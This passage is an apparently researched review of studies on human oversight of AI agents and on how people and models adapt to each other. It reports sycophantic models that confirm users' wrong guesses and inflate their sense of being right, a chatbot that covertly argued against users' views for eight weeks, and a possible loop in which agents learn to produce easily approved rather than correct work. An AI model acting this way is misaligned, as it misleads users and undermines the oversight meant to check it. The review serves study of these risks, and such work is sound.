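Yao looked for a similar pattern in the records of 10,419 competitive programmers. Some showed signs of practising with AI, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among programmers with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Those who had competed in them showed no clear slowdown. This doesn't prove that the contests protect skill, because they select people who have already learned well, and Yao had to infer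 who was using AI.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight damages the abilities it depends on. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Testing an agent beforehand and checking its final output will miss some errors, so people have to oversee it while it works.
2. This takes sustained attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the job, and current software does little to support them.
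3. Long use of AI weakens these same abilities.
4. People therefore become worse at oversight as they continue to do it.
5. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work, careless approvals can train agents to produce work that is easy to approve instead of work that is right.

Final outputs can hide errors, as the fruit fly analysis did, but this doesn't mean that people must do most of the checking during a run. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for properties that require no judgement. Automated checks may deserve a larger role, since Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

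The claim that live oversight is too demanding has much better support. The testers who approved dangerous commands and the programmers who missed silent defects mostly failed to catch the errors, although both groups had the chance to.

The evidence that long use weakens people's abilities is much thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Lira and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, which had 54 students and did not test how well they wrote without AI afterwards. Lower connectivity while a model does the writing may only mean that the person is doing less of the work.

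Mitchell and colleagues also argue that automation gives people fewer occasions to look for evidence and build up knowledge. A survey of developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), partly supports this. Developers said that when they used AI, they spent less time searching documentation, stepping through code to find problems and discussing problems with colleagues. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as much as before.

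The weakest step is applying findings about using AI to overseeing it. Most of the studies compare people who had a model do some of their work with people who didn't. None isolates the effect of overseeing AI. Overseeing is practice at finding errors, so it could improve that skill if people learned what they had missed. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, but they may have been temporarily tired. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked people's confidence in checking AI answers over three rounds of surveys, but their confidence may not match their ability. The experienced patent lawyers are a direct counterexample, since they reviewed applications better after months with AI.

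The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and don't show that it has happened to an agent in use. A developer could weaken the loop by checking users' approvals against independent reviews before training on those approvals.

The argument is easier to defend in a narrower form. People who oversee work they no longer do, or never learned to do, will probably become worse at judging it unless they get practice and feedback. This is most worrying for new staff. Mitchell and colleagues reject the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Go players adapted well to a far stronger machine when they could study its choices and see the results, but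 someone who clicks through approval prompts gets almost no such feedback.

### Would their remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues propose about two dozen measures, including enforced breaks and software that makes users record their own view first. They base these measures on earlier research but don't test them together. Some are meant to keep people alert during a task and others to preserve skill over months, so an employer would need both kinds.

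Regular work without AI is the most direct way to protect skill. If an alert takes five minutes with a model and 15 without, handling five of every 100 alerts unaided would add 50 minutes to 500 minutes of work, or 10%. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The unaided alerts should include difficult ones, and a colleague should review the analyst's mistakes afterwards, since the practice may otherwise achieve little.

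Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, and suggest that staff who miss them take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The errors have to vary, or staff will learn to recognise them.

Tracking how quickly people approve work is a less reliable way to spot a decline. Approvals may speed up because a reviewer has stopped reading or has become more skilled, and objections may fall because the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving each request open for a minute without reading it.

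Extra checks before consequential actions could also backfire if people get used to clicking through them. Training people to read AI output critically may help, but it didn't seem to be enough for the physicians with AI training who received flawed advice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing overseers who already have the expertise to evaluate an agent's work. That protects current work, but employers also have to train future experts. A security team could have junior analysts investigate alerts alone at first, then compare their reasoning with the model's and with a senior colleague's. This would be slower than giving them the model's answer from the first day, and the team would have to accept the delay before knowing which juniors would benefit.

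## What happens when people and models adapt to each other?

Over a year of working with an analyst, a model's answers may shift towards what the analyst believes, and the analyst may start to judge alerts the way the model does. This two-way change, or *co-adaptation*, can spread good judgement as well as bad. The outcome depends largely on whether anything outside the pair corrects the errors they share.

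### Four channels

| Channel | What changes | Example from the security team |
|---|---|---|
| Revision within a conversation | The model's answers, and the person's view of the case | The analyst says an alert looks harmless, and the model lists harmless explanations |
| Memory and personal settings | Stored notes and instructions about the user | The model keeps a note that this analyst rarely quarantines laptops |
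| Retraining on human feedback | The model itself, for everyone who uses it | The company trains the next version on verdicts that analysts accepted |
| Habits of trust | How closely the person checks | After fifty good verdicts, the analyst stops opening the logs |

Each channel needs a different remedy. Starting a new conversation clears what the model picked up in the old one, and deleting a stored note stops it from influencing the model. Retraining is harder to undo, and it affects people who never had the original bias. People's trust can also persist after a model is replaced, so an analyst who stopped checking a reliable model may not start again when the company installs a worse one.

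### A bias that passes from people to a model and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on people's judgements. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements, and it labelled 65% of new sets as sad.

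Finally, 50 new people did the task with the model. They first practised alone, and by the end were answering "more sad" about half the time, which was the correct rate. Then, for each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change theirs. Their first answers drifted from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They weren't copying the model, because they hadn't yet seen its answer for that set. Asking people to answer first may protect their judgement on each case, but here it didn't stop them from absorbing the model's bias over 300 cases.

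The bias didn't grow when people took the model's place in the chain. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model, but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers told participants that the model was a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55% by the last block. The model's consistent answers and participants' belief that an AI would be good at the task therefore both seem to have contributed to the bias.

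The model exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot trained it on different sets of labels, all with the same small bias towards "sad":

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

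If the labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", the faces don't help predict the label, and a model does best by answering "sad" every time. Human judgements fall between random labels and labels that the faces fully predict, so the model relied partly on the faces and partly on the more common answer.

In another experiment, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement in a similar way. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. Both effects were larger in follow-ups where people used only one algorithm, and they grew with practice. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one,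 but the researchers measured equal influence.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

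None of these systems was a language model, and the researchers didn't test whether the effects lasted. They also didn't retrain the model on answers from the people it had influenced. The experiments therefore show that a bias can pass from people to a model and back to people once, but not that it keeps growing if the cycle repeats.

### How fast could a bias grow?

A simple illustration shows what repeated rounds could do. Suppose people start with a bias *b*, and a model trained on their judgements shows *k* times as much. People then move a fraction *w* of the way towards the model, and the company retrains the model on their new judgements. After each round:

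new bias = *b* + *w*(*kb* − *b*) = *b* × [1 + *w*(*k* − 1)]

With *k* = 1.2 and *w* = 0.3, the bias grows by 6% a round and reaches about 1.8 times its original size after ten rounds. These values are invented. Small changes to the arrangement would stop the growth:

| Arrangement | Bias after ten rounds, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the model every round | 1.8 times |
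| The company trains the model once and never again | 1.2 times |
| The model copies the bias without exaggerating it (*k* = 1) | Unchanged |
| People also correct a tenth of their bias each round, using known outcomes | 0.6 times |
| The model is accurate (*k* = 0) | 0.03 times |

The bias grows only if the model exaggerates it, people shift their judgements towards the model's, and the company keeps retraining the model on those judgements. Even then, people would only have to correct about 6% of their bias each round to cancel the growth. A security team could provide this correction by training the model on cases that investigators have confirmed instead of on every verdict an analyst accepted. The team could also collect some judgements from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

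In the faces experiment, *k* was about 5 and people moved on average about 40% of the way towards the model, so bias grew much faster in the first round than in the illustration. That pace couldn't continue, because bias in that task can't exceed 50 points. In the main dots experiment, people moved only about 8% of the way towards the biased algorithm. Because the values differ so much between two simple tasks, the formula is useful for finding what stops the growth, but not for forecasting its speed in a real job.

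### Agreement that pleases the user

Language models can also reinforce a user's mistake within a single conversation through *sycophancy*, which is agreement that pleases the user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model can do this without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a number game. They told 557 people that 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another example. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule.

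| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths explain why even a perfectly logical person could be misled. Suppose someone thinks the rules "up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that random even numbers would go up by two only once in 100 examples. If they assume the chatbot chose its example independently of their guess, they will conclude from 8, 10, 12 that "up by two" is 100 times as likely as the alternative. But if the chatbot picked the example to fit their guess, it would have shown something similar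 under either rule, so the example is not evidence for either.

This was a five-minute game with little at stake, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. The result still matters for checking a model's work, because examples can mislead even when every one passes a fact-check. So an analyst who suspects a harmless backup should ask what evidence would distinguish a backup from data theft, rather than ask for signs of a backup.

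Sycophancy also affects how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an experiment reported in their 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model scored about one point higher on believing they were in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship.

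The experiment compared the two models only with each other, so some of the gap may come from the critical model making people less sure of themselves. It also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. And a model given only one side of a conflict can't determine who was right. But participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted that model more, which suggests that users' approval is a poor guide to whether advice is good.

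Like careless approvals, this preference for agreement could feed back into training, because a model trained to earn high ratings will probably learn to agree more. Batista and Griffiths list this as one possible cause of the behaviour they observed, along with others such as the model treating a guess as a request for supporting examples. None of these experiments retrained a model on its users' ratings, so they are better evidence that people prefer agreement than that this preference makes models agree more.

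Agreement doesn't always make people more certain. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to strengthen some people's political views and weaken others'. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views, with no sign of strengthening those views. Arguing for a political position is different from telling someone they behaved well in a quarrel, so both results may be right. Sycophancy seems most likely to mislead people when they have little other evidence or badly want to be right.

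### Does memory make people rely on a model more?

A model with a memory can adapt to one user over many conversations. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them.

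Over the days, people in all three groups felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither kind of personal information clearly changed these trends. The third group's model kept no information between sessions, so its rising ratings must reflect a change in the people. This matters for employers because staff may come to trust a model more even if it hasn't improved.

On the last day, participants took a test in which the model suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Personal information didn't lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. But people whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, and the amount of personal information they shared rose faster. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for multiple tests, so they need to be replicated.

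Trust in a model may also affect how people relate to each other. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which users became nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic model as to close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real social interactions. Most people given a choice of response style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. If the same happens at work, an analyst might stop consulting colleagues who would have disagreed.

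### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best direct test of whether a model can gradually change people's opinions without their noticing found very little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

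The difference may be partly due to how much the chatbot argues. One that waits for an economic policy to come up may get few chances, and an argument made in passing can't include much evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute AI's persuasive advantage largely to how quickly it can supply information. After coaching, expert persuaders could match the AI if the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

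Evidence also seems to matter when a model corrects a false belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with a model that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 11.6 points. Models told to persuade without evidence had much less effect. A model's ability to change minds can therefore improve people's judgement when what it says is accurate.

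The effects of open persuasion can also last. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. But such conversations usually work only if people take part, and people can close the chat. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments assigning people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies.

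Their result is good evidence against large, hidden shifts in political opinion over two months. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because their chatbot argued against what users believed on one topic, whereas a sycophantic model can agree with them on every topic. It also provides little evidence about specialised work, where people may have no settled opinion to defend. The people judging faces had no reason to resist the model, and their answers shifted within one session.

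### Switching between agreement and correction

Developers can also deliberately make a model adapt. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from a conflict between correcting users and keeping their trust. A model is most useful if it is right where the user tends to be wrong. But if it often contradicts users when they feel sure, they may lose trust in it and ignore it when they need help.

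In their model of human behaviour, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, the chance that they follow the AI equals the share of confident cases on which it agrees with them. Suppose an analyst is right about 50% of the alerts they are unsure of, and the AI is right about 80% of those alerts. If the AI agrees with the analyst on every confident case, the analyst always follows it on the others and gets 80% of them right. If it disagrees on 40% of the confident cases, the analyst follows it only 60% of the time and gets 68% right.

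Amin, Yin and Khanna therefore train two models. The *aligned* model learns to predict the person's own answers on cases where people are confident, and the *complementary* model learns to be right on the cases people find hard. For each new case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to know how confident the person is. They tested it on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, with a simulated person who was right 65.1% of the time alone:

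| System | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the best team result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching system | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching produced the best team, but there was no synergy, because the system would have scored 7.5 points higher without the person. The person was simulated and followed the same rule that the researchers had designed the system around. The test therefore shows that switching helps if people behave this way, which would have to be tested with real people. The researchers also stopped training the models early to leave room for the person to contribute.

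A more serious worry is that the aligned model is sycophantic by design. It learns the person's answers, including the wrong ones, so it will tend to support confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, where a confident person never changes their mind. But real people sometimes do, like the physicians who revised their diagnoses after reading a model's analysis. An objection could be the most valuable thing the model offers a doctor who is confident and wrong.

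### Matching personalities

Another approach is to match the model's manner to the person it works with. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents to write and illustrate online advertisements for a think tank. A line in each agent's instructions made it high or low on each of five standard personality traits, such as extraversion (being outgoing) and conscientiousness (being careful and organised). The participants filled in a short personality questionnaire, and other people rated the 7,266 finished advertisements.

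The largest effects came from bad matches. Quality was 0.39 standard deviations lower when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, 0.29 lower when conscientious people worked with an agreeable agent, and 0.26 lower when neurotic people, who worry easily, worked with a conscientious agent. Some matches helped. For example, conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious agent. The pairings had no clear effect on how well people thought they worked with the agent, so asking users which personality they like may not identify the one that improves their work.

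The chat records suggest a reason for the three worst results. In each of those pairings, the agent questioned the person slightly less and followed directions slightly more than an agent low in the same trait. If that explains the lower quality, the amount of disagreement may matter more than personality. This explanation is tentative because Ju and Aral looked for it only after finding the three effects, and they used a language model to label the conversations.

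The experiment took place in October 2024, so current agents may respond differently to the same instructions. A company would also need to match new users with agents and compare their work with that of people given an ordinary agent, which the experiment didn't do. Each session lasted only 40 minutes, too short to show whether a good match stays good once the person is used to the agent.
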